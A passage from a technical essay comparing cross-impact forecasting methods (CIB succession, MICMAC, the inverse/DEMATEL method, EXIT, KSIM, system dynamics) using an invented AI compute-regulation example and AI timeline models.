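Someone could easily mistake these for waves of boom and regulation. But the local rule, applied to the same scores, produces no cycle. From Fast-Light-Low it proceeds as follows:

1. Regulation has a gap of 4 and compute a gap of 2, so regulation becomes Strict.
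2. Compute now has a gap of 6 and safety spending a gap of 4, so compute becomes Slow.
3. Safety spending has a gap of 4 and regulation a gap of 2, so safety spending becomes High.
4. Compute and regulation tie with gaps of 2. If compute changes, the result is Fast-Strict-High.

If regulation changes at the tie instead, or both change together, the path is longer but still ends in Fast-Strict-High. The other five inconsistent combinations end there too. The two cycles therefore come from updating all descriptors at once, not from the scores. Each descriptor responds to a state that another is leaving in the same step.

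Schweizer and colleagues found the same problem in a matrix with real expert scores. Their descriptors were population, income per person and education, each with a high, medium and low state, which makes 27 combinations. Under the global rule, eight of these led into a cycle between two high-population scenarios, one with low income and medium education and the other with medium income and low education. The cycle disappeared under every rule that changed one descriptor at a time, and they concluded that it was probably an artefact of simultaneous updating.

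Some cycles do come from the scores. Without safety spending, the example reduces to a balancing loop in which fast compute brings strict regulation, strict regulation slows compute, slow compute brings light regulation, and light regulation speeds compute up again. No combination is consistent, and the cycle appears under all four rules. A real loop of this kind might settle at moderate growth under moderate regulation, but the example can't represent that because each descriptor has only two states. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) cites Salo and colleagues' criticism that consistency tests sometimes admit very few scenarios or none.

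Even when a rule produces no cycles, it can determine which consistent scenario a path reaches. Under the adiabatic rule with compute ranked fastest, Fast-Light-Low becomes Slow-Light-Low in one step, because compute slows before regulation can respond. Fast-Light-Low leads to Fast-Strict-High only if compute is ranked slowest. Data-centre building might respond more slowly than safety budgets and legislation, but the matrix contains no information about speed.

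Weimer-Jehle defines an outcome's *weight* as the number of starting combinations that lead to it. Analysts sometimes treat weight as a rough sign of importance, but the weights in the example vary widely with the rule.

| Updating rule | Weight of Fast-Strict-High | Weight of Slow-Light-Low | Combinations in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Local | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Adiabatic: compute, then regulation, then safety spending | 4 | 4 | 0 |

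### Steps with probabilities

Schweizer and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with chance. They treated succession as a *Markov chain*, a process in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the present state. Their simplest version picks a descriptor at random and moves it to its best-supported state. In the others, any single descriptor can change to any of its states, with probability

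f(β × Δ) / (f(0) + Σ f(β × Δ′)).

Here Δ is the impact sum of the new state minus that of the current state, and the sum in the formula covers every possible single change. The function f rises with Δ, so better-supported changes are more likely. The number β, which they call stringency, sets how closely the process follows the experts' scores. A small β makes the steps almost random, and a large β makes them almost the same as under the local rule.

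If f is the exponential function and β is 1 in the three-descriptor example, regulation has an 86 percent chance of changing to Strict from Fast-Light-Low, and compute has a 12 percent chance of changing to Slow. Across all possible paths, the chance of reaching Fast-Strict-High before Slow-Light-Low is 77 percent. It falls to 55 percent if β is 0.5. Both figures depend on a value of β that no expert supplied, so they are less reliable as forecasts than they look.

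The long-run results in the population study also depended heavily on the choice of f. Schweizer and colleagues measured their uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one scenario is certain and 4.75 when all 27 are equally likely. The exponential function gave an entropy of 0.098, and the process was almost certain to end in low population, high income and high education. The arctangent function, which penalises poorly supported changes much less, gave 3.57 with the same scores and β.

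Some findings depended less on the choice of rule. The scenario with low population, high income and high education was the strongest under every rule. Its opposite, with high population, low income and low education, was also stable under every rule except the arctangent one, which made every scenario less stable. Schweizer and colleagues connect this second scenario with the "demographic trap" that keeps some poor countries from completing the shift to smaller families and more schooling.

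The chain also showed possible routes out of the trap, which the ordinary consistency test does not provide. With the exponential function, the most likely routes began with a fall in population to medium or low, each with a probability of only 5 percent per step. With the arctangent function, another possible route ran through income. From high population, medium income and low education, the process had a 40 percent chance of falling back into the trap and the same chance of moving on to medium education. Schweizer and colleagues, who call the results "suggestive rather than predictive", took this as a sign that efforts to expand education work better while the economy is growing, and found support for it in a review of demographic research. That agreement is encouraging but weaker than a test against new data, since the experts who gave the scores may have drawn on the same research.

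### Pushing the system into another scenario

If two scenarios are consistent, a government may want to know how to get from one to the other. Campfens, Duygan and Binder (2025) studied this in *Initiating social tipping dynamics in energy transitions* for Pully, a Swiss municipality with ambitious energy targets. They built consistent scenarios and identified the dominant stabilising and reinforcing feedback loops in them. They then used succession to find intervention points, where a small change could set off the loops that lead to the most desired scenario.

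The three-descriptor example shows why such a result needs checking under more than one rule. Suppose the system starts at Slow-Light-Low and the government makes regulation strict without committing to keep it strict. Under the local rule, safety spending rises next because it has the largest gap, and the path goes on to Fast-Strict-High. Under the adiabatic rule with compute first and regulation second, regulation returns to Light before safety spending has responded, so the system is back at Slow-Light-Low.

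If the government instead keeps regulation strict until the other two descriptors have adjusted, the order no longer matters. Safety spending becomes High and compute becomes Fast, and this combination then supports strict regulation by itself. The result is the same under all four rules, so it depends only on the scores. If the scores were right, a brief period of strict regulation might achieve nothing, while a lasting one would change the whole system.

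### Steps as periods of time

A step of succession does not necessarily represent a year. Schweizer and colleagues caution that succession makes sense only for descriptors that can change back. Economic growth can rise and fall, but a technical breakthrough cannot be undone, so a path in which a breakthrough occurs and is later reversed needs careful interpretation. The same would apply to a descriptor for whether a developer has publicly released a model's weights.

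In 2019, Vögele and colleagues proposed dynamic CIB, which includes time explicitly. Some descriptors have thresholds, and if a descriptor reaches its threshold by the end of a period, the analysts build a new matrix for the next period. The successive scenarios form a branching tree. For AI, a threshold could represent a law that takes effect only once training runs pass a certain size. But analysts cannot know in advance which thresholds the scenarios will reach, so they may have to go back to the experts several times.

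Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, proposes a simpler procedure but does not apply it to a case. Experts fill in one matrix for every period at the start. The analyst then finds the consistent scenarios for each period, picks the one with the highest weight, and joins the chosen scenarios into a chain that Zhao describes as the most probable path. The weights depend on the updating rule, so Zhao asks policymakers to choose a rule that matches their style of policy. The global rule represents radical change, and the local rule represents solving one problem at a time.

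The chain therefore depends partly on that choice. In the three-descriptor example, the local rule selects Fast-Strict-High, while the global rule and the adiabatic rule in the table above both give ties. Zhao recognises that ties can make a chain jump from an extremely good scenario in one period to an extremely bad one in the next, and suggests extra weights or an expert vote to prevent this. The jump is possible because the scenario chosen for one period does not influence the choice for the next. In a path for AI compute, it would need to, because data centres built in one period still exist in the next.

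Ross carries each period's scenario forward as the starting point for the next, and adds shocks. His paper, which has not been through peer review, applies the method to the energy transition with 15 descriptors of three states each, or more than 14 million combinations. The scores come from language models standing in for an expert panel, a procedure set out in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026). Ross ran 500 simulated paths for each of several set-ups:

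- one period with an unusually strong shock;
- three alternative matrices, each with its own level of shocks;
- scores drawn at random around the panel's estimates, with a spread that widens every period;
- ordinary random shocks alone.

In the runs with one strong shock, an average of 43 percent of periods ended in an inconsistent scenario, partly because Ross limited the number of updating steps within a period and many paths ran out before settling. With randomly drawn scores, 2.8 percent of paths ended in high emissions, an outcome that stayed at or near zero in the other set-ups. A forecaster who used only the panel's best estimates would probably have missed it. The 2.8 percent depends on how widely Ross let the scores vary and on the shocks he added, so it is not a probability of high emissions. He also stresses that the set-ups differ in several ways at once, so comparing their results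 does not isolate the effect of any single cause.

Ross calls such paths "structured expert judgement stepped through time on a thin cross-impact scaffold" and considers them useful for exploration and stress tests. Nobody has checked the steps against data on how real systems adjust, and he rejects their use as quantitative evidence for appraising policies.

Ross and colleagues go further, arguing that when every descriptor moves once per period, the apparent order of events comes from the length of the period and not from the network of influences. Running succession as a dynamic model also treats the experts' scores as measured rates of change, which the experts never estimated. This criticism does not apply to the consistency test itself, which does not describe order or speed. But the test does not show which factor has the most influence once all the indirect effects are counted. To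 answer that, Ross and colleagues drop succession and calculate the chains of indirect effects directly from the scores around a single consistent scenario.

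## Third view: compute indirect effects from the direct scores

In the third view, experts score only the direct effects, one pair of factors at a time, and analysts calculate the indirect effects from those scores. This is because direct effects are much easier to judge. An expert on planning law can judge whether strict AI rules slow the building of data centres, but it is much harder to judge how the same rules change AI capability through their combined effects on data, safety budgets, revenue and later legislation.

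Panula-Ontto argues for this division of labour on practical grounds. Experts have little time, many have no training in modelling, and nobody can keep every detail of a large model in mind. But experts can usually compare two factors, and his trials suggest that a panel can complete a matrix of direct scores in a one-day workshop.

The number of possible chains supports Panula-Ontto's argument. In a five-factor matrix, up to 16 chains can connect one factor to another without repeating a factor, counting the direct link. In a fifteen-factor matrix, there can be about 17 billion. But he does not test his argument. An expert may still have a good sense of the overall effect without tracing any chains, as the first view assumes.

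The calculation is valid only if the cells contain direct effects and nothing else. Otherwise it counts some indirect effects twice.

### MICMAC: powers of the matrix

Duperrin and Godet's 1973 ranking method is now known as MICMAC, from the French for "cross-impact matrix multiplication applied to classification". It finds indirect effects by multiplying the matrix by itself. In the squared matrix, the cell for the effect of regulation (R) on capability (K) is the sum, over all two-step paths from R to K, of the product of the two scores on each path. MICMAC ignores signs, so the cell is 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 7. The cubed matrix does the same for three-step paths, and so on.

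At each power, the analyst ranks the factors again by their row and column sums. According to Panula-Ontto, the analyst stops when the order no longer changes. The row sums for the five-factor matrix are as follows.

| Power | K | C | R | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct scores) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 38 | 42 | 28 | 28 | 14 |
| 4 | 140 | 114 | 98 | 76 | 38 |
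| 5 | 424 | 420 | 266 | 280 | 140 |
| 6 | 1,372 | 1,272 | 980 | 848 | 424 |
| 7 | 4,504 | 4,116 | 2,968 | 2,744 | 1,372 |

From the sixth power on, the order is K, C, R, D, S. Regulation falls from joint first to third because half of its direct influence goes to safety spending, which only weakly affects anything else. Compute rises because all of its influence goes to capability, which affects both compute and regulation.

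An *eigenvector* of the matrix is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it, and its *eigenvalue* is the factor by which it grows. The row sums are a mixture of eigenvectors, and their order settles because the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gradually outgrows the others. The largest eigenvalue is 3.22, and its eigenvector has the proportions K 1, C 0.93, R 0.68, D 0.62 and S 0.31. The next largest eigenvalues have an absolute value of 2.09, so their contribution shrinks by about a third relative to the first with each multiplication. This is why regulation and data change places a few times before the order settles.

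For some matrices the order never settles. If the forecaster deletes regulation from the example, the only loop left is the two-step one between compute and capability. Capability then ties with data at every odd power and with compute at every even power. ADVIAN, a later variant, offers a way to avoid this problem. It also adds up the row sums from successive powers, so the analyst can see how far apart the factors are as well as their order.

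Panula-Ontto notes that MICMAC matrices usually contain only zeros and ones. When the example's scores are reduced to yes or no, regulation ranks first, capability second, and the other three factors tie for last. Regulation directly influences three factors, more than any other factor does, and a yes-or-no matrix cannot show that its path through safety spending is weak.

The method has spread despite these limitations. Balouli (2026), in *MICMAC in Prospective and Foresight Studies*, counted 921 English-language journal articles on it between 2016 and 2025. The annual number rose from 26 in 2016 to 197 in 2025. Only 8.5 percent of the articles used MICMAC alone, and more than half combined it with interpretive structural modelling, which arranges factors in levels according to which ones influence which.

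For policy questions, MICMAC's most serious limitation is that it ignores signs. It gives regulation 7 points for its two-step paths to capability, but those paths add up to −3 when signs are included. Likewise, it counts the three loops through regulation as +14, but their signed sum is −6. A high rank therefore shows that a factor matters a good deal, but not whether it helps or hinders.

Putting the signs back does not solve the problem. The signed matrix's eigenvalue with the largest absolute value is −2.85, so the row sums eventually change sign with every multiplication and the ranking never settles. Panula-Ontto also objects that MICMAC gives no figure for the effect of one particular factor on another, and that it compares a direct ranking with an indirect one instead of adding direct and indirect effects.

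### Adding up every chain

The inverse method deals with these objections by adding up all the powers, with their signs, after shrinking the scores:

T = I + aB + a²B² + a³B³ + … = (I − aB)⁻¹.

B is the signed matrix and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The *scaling factor* a multiplies every score, so a two-step chain shrinks by a², a three-step chain by a³, and so on. The second equality holds because multiplying the series by (I − aB) cancels every term except I.

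The sum is finite only if the *spectral radius* of aB, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. For the five-factor matrix, a must be below about 0.35. The table below shows the total effects for a = 0.2. Each row gives the long-run effects if something outside the matrix keeps pushing that factor up by one unit.

| Sustained push on | C | D | K | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
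| **C** (compute) | 1.238 | −0.059 | 0.743 | 0.119 | 0.297 |
| **D** (data) | 0.158 | 0.960 | 0.495 | 0.079 | 0.198 |
| **K** (deployed capability) | 0.396 | −0.099 | 1.238 | 0.198 | 0.495 |
| **S** (safety spending) | 0.079 | −0.020 | 0.248 | 1.040 | 0.099 |
| **R** (regulation) | −0.248 | −0.188 | −0.149 | 0.376 | 0.941 |

A push on regulation lowers capability by 0.149, although the direct score is zero. The three two-step paths contribute 0.2² × −3 = −0.12, and feedback adds the remaining −0.029. Every loop in the matrix passes through capability. For each unit of change in capability, the compute loop contributes 0.2² × 6 = 0.24 units and the three regulation loops together contribute 0.2³ × −6 = −0.048. The net change of 0.192 units then produces another 0.192², and so on. This series multiplies the initial −0.12 by 1 / (1 − 0.192) = 1.238, which gives −0.149.

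The total effect of regulation on compute is −0.248, compared with a direct effect of −0.2 after scaling. The indirect effects through data (−0.032) and safety spending (+0.032) cancel, so the extra reduction comes from feedback, in which less compute lowers capability and therefore the revenue that pays for compute. A push on safety spending raises compute by 0.079, even though safety spending has no direct effect on compute.

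The diagonal shows where each factor ends up after its own push has fed back through the loops. Compute ends at 1.238 because its reinforcing loop with capability amplifies the push. Regulation ends at 0.941 because it lowers capability, which weakens the demand for regulation.

These figures give the forecaster a signed number for every pair, which MICMAC does not provide. They also depend on treating the scores as measured quantities. The numbers have no units such as dollars or chips, so 0.079 is meaningful only relative to the other cells.

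### DEMATEL and input-output analysis

Forecasters have used this sum for decades under another name. DEMATEL, short for Decision Making Trial and Evaluation Laboratory, divides the direct matrix by its largest absolute row or column sum to get a matrix N, and then calculates

N + N² + N³ + … = N(I − N)⁻¹.

This is the same sum without the initial push, and the division sets the scaling factor, a. In the five-factor matrix the largest sum is 6, in the capability column, so DEMATEL would set a to one-sixth. The rule keeps a chain's effect from growing as the chain gets longer, but does not always make it shrink. If two factors each score +3 on the other and have no other links, both scores become 1 after division, so a push passes back and forth between them without weakening and the sum is infinite. Panula-Ontto therefore says that the formula normally works, but not always.

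Economists know the inverse from Wassily Leontief's input-output analysis. An input-output table records how much each industry needs from every other industry to make one unit of its own product. If consumers buy one more car, the carmaker orders steel, the steelmaker orders electricity, and the power station orders fuel. Write A for the table, D for what consumers buy and Y for what industries must produce. Then Y = AY + D, so

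Y = (I − A)⁻¹D.

The inverse adds up the orders, the further orders they cause, and so on. It needs no scaling factor because an industry's inputs normally cost less than its output, so each round of orders is smaller than the last.

Klimek, Poledna and Thurner (2019), in *Economic resilience from input-output susceptibility improves predictions of economic growth and recovery*, tested an extension of Leontief's model on 56 industries in 43 countries. They simulated small random disturbances to each country's economy and used the results to estimate how strongly each industry responds to a shock in any other. Responses estimated from data for 2000 correlated at 0.83 with the industries' average yearly changes in output up to 2014, compared with 0.56 for industry size alone.

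In a second test, they inferred the shock behind one year's changes and used it to predict output a year later. Their predictions were more accurate than those of standard statistical models that extrapolate from an industry's own past. The advantage was greatest for 2010, as economies recovered from the financial crisis, even over statistical models fitted to the whole period.

This is good evidence that adding up chains can improve forecasts when the links come from records of what industries bought from one another. It is much weaker evidence for a matrix of expert scores, because a score of +2 from regulation to safety spending is a judgement on a scale of 3, not a recorded transaction. Leontief's tables also normally contain no negative entries, so each further round of orders adds to the one before. In a cross-impact matrix, further rounds may cancel earlier ones, and Ross and colleagues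 advise against interpreting the rounds of such a sum separately.

### EXIT: chains without loops

A forecaster may accept the idea of multiplying along chains and still object to counting loops. Panula-Ontto takes this position in EXIT, his Express Cross-Impact Technique. The factors in EXIT are hypotheses about the future that will turn out true or false, such as "new nuclear plants are constructed". A positive score means that the second hypothesis becomes more likely if the first is true. EXIT values the chains in three steps:

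1. Divide every score by the largest score the scale allows, so that +3 on a scale of 4 becomes 0.75.
2. Multiply the results along each chain from the cause to the effect, leaving out any chain that visits a hypothesis twice.
3. Add up the products, including the direct link.

Panula-Ontto illustrates this with the Finnish electricity system, using his own scores. A higher electricity price directly promotes wind and solar power, with a score of 0.75. It also makes higher renewable subsidies less likely (−0.75), and those subsidies promote wind and solar (0.75). The indirect effect through subsidies is −0.75 × 0.75 = −0.5625, so the total effect of the price is 0.75 − 0.5625 = 0.1875, a quarter of the direct effect.

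The price has no direct effect on electricity storage. Its effect through wind and solar is 0.1875 × 0.5 = 0.094, and its effect through nuclear power is 0.25 × −0.25 = −0.063. The total is 0.031. Counting only the route through wind and solar would give an effect three times as large.

EXIT leaves out loops because it treats each factor as a hypothesis. Once a forecaster assumes that electricity prices rise, no chain of consequences can make that hypothesis any truer. Panula-Ontto describes this reasoning as closer to Bayesian inference than to a simulation of a changing system. He accepts that loops may belong in the calculation if the factors represent something other than hypotheses, and recommends DEMATEL for that case.

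The five-factor matrix is such a case, because its factors are quantities that can keep rising. On its scale of 3, EXIT gives regulation an effect of −0.33 on compute, the same as the direct effect. The chains through data and safety spending again cancel, and EXIT excludes the chain from regulation to compute to capability and back to compute, so the investment loop that made regulation's effect a quarter larger in the inverse method has no influence here. EXIT would suit a matrix of one-off events, such as a law passing or a developer releasing a model's weights, but for compute and capability it would omit the most important loop.

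Excluding loops also makes the calculation harder. Inverting a fifteen-factor matrix takes a fraction of a second, whereas EXIT may have to go through billions of chains for each pair of factors. Panula-Ontto's software calculates the short chains exactly and estimates the rest from a sample. He thinks this is accurate enough given how rough the scores are.

### The inverse around a consistent scenario

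A matrix for cross-impact balance analysis has several scores for each pair of descriptors, so the inverse cannot be calculated from it directly. Ross and colleagues choose one consistent scenario and keep only the scores between its states, which leaves one number per ordered pair of descriptors. They then choose a so that the spectral radius is 0.9, and calculate the inverse. Each consistent scenario therefore has its own matrix and its own total effects.

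In the three-descriptor example, only four scores remain around Fast-Strict-High: +2 from compute to regulation, −1 from regulation to compute, +2 from regulation to safety spending, and +2 from safety spending to compute.

The rule for choosing the scaling factor a gives 0.41. The direct effect of regulation on compute is then −0.41, and the total effect is +0.34, because the path through safety spending outweighs the direct link. The consistency test also paired strict rules with fast compute, but in the inverse method the total effect would be negative if a were below 0.25.

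Ross and colleagues apply the method to the energy transition, again with scores from a simulated panel of language models. Their matrix has 15 descriptors and yields five consistent scenarios: two locked into fossil fuels, two intermediate and one close to net-zero emissions. The spectral radius of the unscaled scores is between 10.3 and 17.1, so *a* has to be between 0.053 and 0.087.

In their net-zero scenario, the descriptor "energy security pressure" has a diagonal entry of −0.39, which means a sustained upward push on that pressure ends up reducing it. The entry is also negative in both fossil-fuel scenarios, at −0.43 and −0.88, but above 1.2 in the two intermediate ones. The reversal comes entirely from feedback, so no direct score shows it.

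An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, after scaling, security pressure raises climate policy by 1, climate policy lowers security pressure by 0.5, and climate policy and renewable energy each raise the other by 1.1. A scare over fuel supplies then puts a constant upward push of one unit on security pressure. In the long run, policy ends 3.4 units higher and renewables 3.8 units higher, but security pressure ends 0.72 units lower than it began, because the growth in policy, reinforced by renewables, lowers it by more than the scare raises it.

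For any matrix with a finite sum, a diagonal entry can be negative only if changes in the other factors would grow without limit once this one was held fixed. In the invented case, policy and renewables return 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times any change, so only the balancing loop through security pressure keeps them from growing without limit. The −0.39 therefore implies that changes in the other 14 descriptors would also grow without limit at the chosen scale. A small enough scaling factor would make the entry positive. Determining whether a real energy system behaves like this requires data on energy systems as well as the scores.

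### Which way the influence runs

Ross and colleagues also use the method to find the descriptors that most influence the rest of the system. These results appear to have a problem, which they partly acknowledge in a footnote. The footnote says that their matrix of total effects is the *transpose* of the ordinary response to a push, with rows and columns swapped. They treat this as a convention and consider their reading of the entries consistent with it.

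A single link is enough to test that reading. Suppose there are only two descriptors, and A influences B with strength w. In the paper's equations, every descriptor also tends to return to its starting level. The rates of change are therefore

- for A: (push on A) − A;
- for B: (push on B) + w × A − B.

If A gets a steady push of 1, A settles at 1 and B settles at w. If B gets the push instead, B settles at 1 and A stays at 0. The paper stores the link from A to B in the row for B and the column for A, and the ordinary response has w in the same place. The transpose moves w to the row for A and the column for B. In the paper, the entry in row k and column i is the effect on k of a push on i, so the transpose gives w as the effect on A of a push on B, when that effect is actually 0.

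| | Effect on B of a push on A | Effect on A of a push on B |
|---|---|---|
| The link as assumed | w | 0 |
| The paper's formula, as the paper reads it | 0 | w |

A column sum measures incoming influence, so the paper's reading reverses the link. The column for B sums to w, which the paper would call B's outgoing influence, although B influences nothing.

The method does not require the transpose. Ross and colleagues say they follow Klimek and colleagues, who define the entry in row k and column i as the change in industry k after a shock to industry i. For the single link, Klimek and colleagues' formula correctly puts w in the row for B and the column for A.

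In a larger matrix, mixing up rows and columns can change a policy conclusion. In the five-factor example, a push on regulation lowers capability by 0.149, while a push on capability raises regulation by 0.495. Someone who made this mistake would conclude that a push on regulation raises capability by 0.495.

The result most affected in the energy study is again about energy security pressure. In one of the fossil-fuel scenarios, this descriptor has the largest column sum, 9.94, and Ross and colleagues conclude that changing it would cause the widest changes elsewhere. If the formulas are applied as printed, the sum instead means that energy security pressure is the descriptor most affected by the others. This difference matters to a government deciding where to intervene. Under the same formulas, the curves for a push on policy stringency would show how strongly a push on each of the other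 14 descriptors affects policy stringency. The published figures could still be right if the software stores the matrix the other way round from the formulas.

The same question affects their measure of how hard it is to move from one scenario to another. Using the transposed matrix, they calculate 4.22 for moving from the net-zero scenario to an intermediate one and 4.82 for moving back. The untransposed matrix would generally give different values. Transposing a matrix doesn't change its diagonal, so the −0.39 still holds as a result about the matrix.

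### What the totals leave out about time

The inverse gives only the long-run result. Ross and colleagues use the same equations to calculate the path towards it and see which descriptors respond first. They argue that this order comes from the network of influences, unlike the order in succession.

However, their equations make every descriptor return towards its starting level at the same basic speed, so any difference in timing must come from the links between descriptors. For AI, this would mean that a power supply for data centres adjusts as readily as a safety budget. These speeds affect the order of the responses but not the long-run totals, as long as the system still settles.

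Ross and colleagues stress that a unit of time in their model does not correspond to any calendar period. They suggest asking the experts how long the fastest descriptor would take to respond meaningfully, and using the answer to put dates on the whole path. That would stretch or shrink the time axis, but it would not account for some factors being slower than others. Accounting for that requires a separate speed estimate for each factor.

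## Fourth view: replace the matrix with a simulation over time

The fourth view holds that a table of single scores omits more than the speed of each factor. A new law may take years to pass and come into force, which is a *delay*. Data centres built this year still run next year, so compute is a *stock* that builds up. Electricity supply *limits* how many chips can run, and a law may apply only to training runs above a *threshold* size. The +2 from capability to regulation in the five-factor matrix includes none of this information. Modellers who take this view therefore write an equation for how each factor changes and use a computer to calculate the values period by period.

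### Two methods close to the matrix

Julius Kane's KSIM, published in 1972, keeps the matrix of signed scores and adds a clock. Every factor has a level between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest level the forecaster thinks possible. In each short step of length h, the level x of a factor changes according to

new x = x^p, with p = (1 + h × N) / (1 + h × P).

P, the total upward push on the factor, is the sum of each positive score in its column multiplied by the present level of the factor in that score's row. N is the same sum for the negative scores, with the minus signs dropped. A number between 0 and 1 stays between 0 and 1 when raised to any positive power, so no level can leave that range. If P is greater than N, the exponent p is below 1 and the level rises.

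Suppose all five factors start at 0.5 and h is 0.1. Compute gets an upward push of 2 × 0.5 = 1 from capability and a downward push of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 from regulation. Then p is 1.05 / 1.10 = 0.955, and compute rises to 0.516. If compute had started at 0.95, the same pushes would have raised it only to 0.952. Growth therefore slows near the top, so KSIM produces the S-shaped curves that forecasters often expect of new technologies.

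With the scores of the five-factor matrix, however, KSIM always moves capability, regulation, safety spending and compute towards 1 and data towards 0, whatever their starting levels. Capability receives only positive scores, so regulation can delay its rise but never reverse it. Changing regulation's score on compute from −1 to −3 makes compute fall to 0 as well, but capability still rises to 1 because safety spending alone keeps raising it. In reality, AI systems cannot run without compute, but KSIM cannot represent this requirement because it adds the influences together.

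Fuzzy cognitive maps, which Bart Kosko introduced in 1986, use a similar rule. They grew out of cognitive maps, diagrams in which plus and minus arrows show what people believe causes what. Panula-Ontto reproduces one by Taber that links 11 factors in the US cocaine market, among them price, police interdiction and the cartels. Kosko's version gives each arrow a strength and updates every factor at once:

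new level of j = f(Σ w(i,j) × level of i).

Here w(i,j) is the strength of the arrow from i to j, and f squeezes the sum back into a fixed range. The simplest f turns a factor on if the sum is above 0 and off otherwise. If only compute is on at the start, the five-factor matrix produces these steps:

1. capability;
2. compute and regulation;
3. capability and safety spending;
4. compute, capability and regulation;
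5. compute, capability, regulation and safety spending, after which nothing changes.

The end state matches KSIM's. The steps have no duration, so in the model legislators respond to capability as fast as capability responds to compute. Updating everything at once can also create the same false cycles as in cross-impact balance analysis. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed using such maps to identify early warning signs of transformative AI. Experts would draw arrows from each technical milestone to the milestones it leads to, and a milestone with arrows to many others would serve as a warning. This use depends more on the arrows than on the update rule.

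### One loop with a delay

System dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s, separates stocks from the flows that fill and drain them. The modeller also has to state how long each response takes. An invented example with the loop from capability to regulation to compute shows how much these delays can matter.

Let compute double every year without regulation, and let capability rise in proportion to compute. Regulation slows growth in proportion to the capability that legislators saw d years ago, and it stops growth altogether when that capability reaches 100:

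compute next year = compute this year × 2^(1 − capability d years ago / 100).

Compute starts at 12.5, after several years of doubling.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, no delay | 13 | 39 | 79 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Compute, two-year delay | 13 | 47 | 145 | 231 | 79 | 20 |

Without a delay, compute settles at 100. With a two-year delay, it rises to more than twice that level, collapses, and keeps oscillating. A cross-impact matrix would contain the same scores in both cases, and the inverse method gives only the resting level, which the delayed system passes through without settling there.

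The collapse is implausibly steep because it requires owners to scrap nine-tenths of their compute in four years. A modeller would add a limit on how quickly chips go out of use, and would have to find a value for it.

### The loop through investment

In the five-factor matrix, the +2 from capability to compute stands for revenue and investment that pay for chips. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models this link in detail. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The central quantity in its model is *effective compute*, meaning physical compute adjusted for the efficiency of the software, so that doubling either one has the same effect. The simulation runs in a circle:

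1. Investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software, which increases effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines which work tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
3. Automation raises economic output, and part of that output goes back into AI.

Money takes time to turn into chips. Epoch AI's model includes a steep adjustment cost, because producing many chips quickly makes each additional chip more expensive. Energy supply and the heat from computation can also limit growth.

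An imaginary planner makes the investment decisions that maximise the value of people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows the future, so compute today depends on what AI will be able to do in later years. A matrix has no cell for this kind of effect. Real investors lack such foresight, and Epoch AI offers an extension in which investors learn about the returns as they go. It expects this to make investment and automation more gradual.

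*GATE* is an interactive tool in which users set the strength of each link, so it produces a range of scenarios rather than a single forecast. It has no variable for data, which Epoch AI lists as a limitation. None of its three parts includes safety spending. Users can add policy interventions, but events in the simulation don't trigger them.

### The loop through AI research

AI can also improve AI without new money, by writing code and running experiments that make the next system's software better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, builds its timelines around this loop. It forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

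The forecast date for full automation of coding depends heavily on the assumed strength of the loop. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put that date about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the forecasts became slightly earlier again in August 2026.

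For the August version, the AI Futures Project also gave a simple calculation that it says produces results similar to the full model's. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' coding, and the calculation assumes that its excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. But Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound on today's uplift, and starting from there would add almost two years.

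In the full simulation, human and AI labour together improve the software, better software raises effective compute, and more effective compute lets AI do more of the work. The August version adds a delay because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better software. The delay made very fast progress after the automated coder less likely. With Brendan Halstead's settings, the model gives a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead finds these figures too confident and lowers them to 60 and 80 percent.

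The group can anchor the model to uplift, to company revenue, or to the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. All three give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for more confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs to each. The forecasters say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and one of them looked at the simple model's results before setting his uplift figures.

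This model takes physical compute from a projected series. It uses revenue to help estimate when the automated coder will arrive, but not to determine how many chips are bought. It assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and Eli Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would make the timelines a little longer. The model has no separate variable for safety work, though Halstead thinks it plausible that poor alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably pursue its users' goals, will hold back the automated coder. That would be a reason for the positive score from safety spending to capability in the five-factor matrix. The forecasts are also conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible, with no slowdown by governments.

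### Is the research loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) look for the conditions for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep accelerating without further growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. As in the third view, they multiply the links along each loop and add up the loops. But each of their links is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity after a 1 percent change in another. Unlike a score of +2, an elasticity can in principle be measured.

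Their main loop runs from algorithmic efficiency to capability, from capability to research effort, and from research effort back to efficiency. *Algorithmic efficiency* rises when developers need less training compute to reach the same capability. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1.

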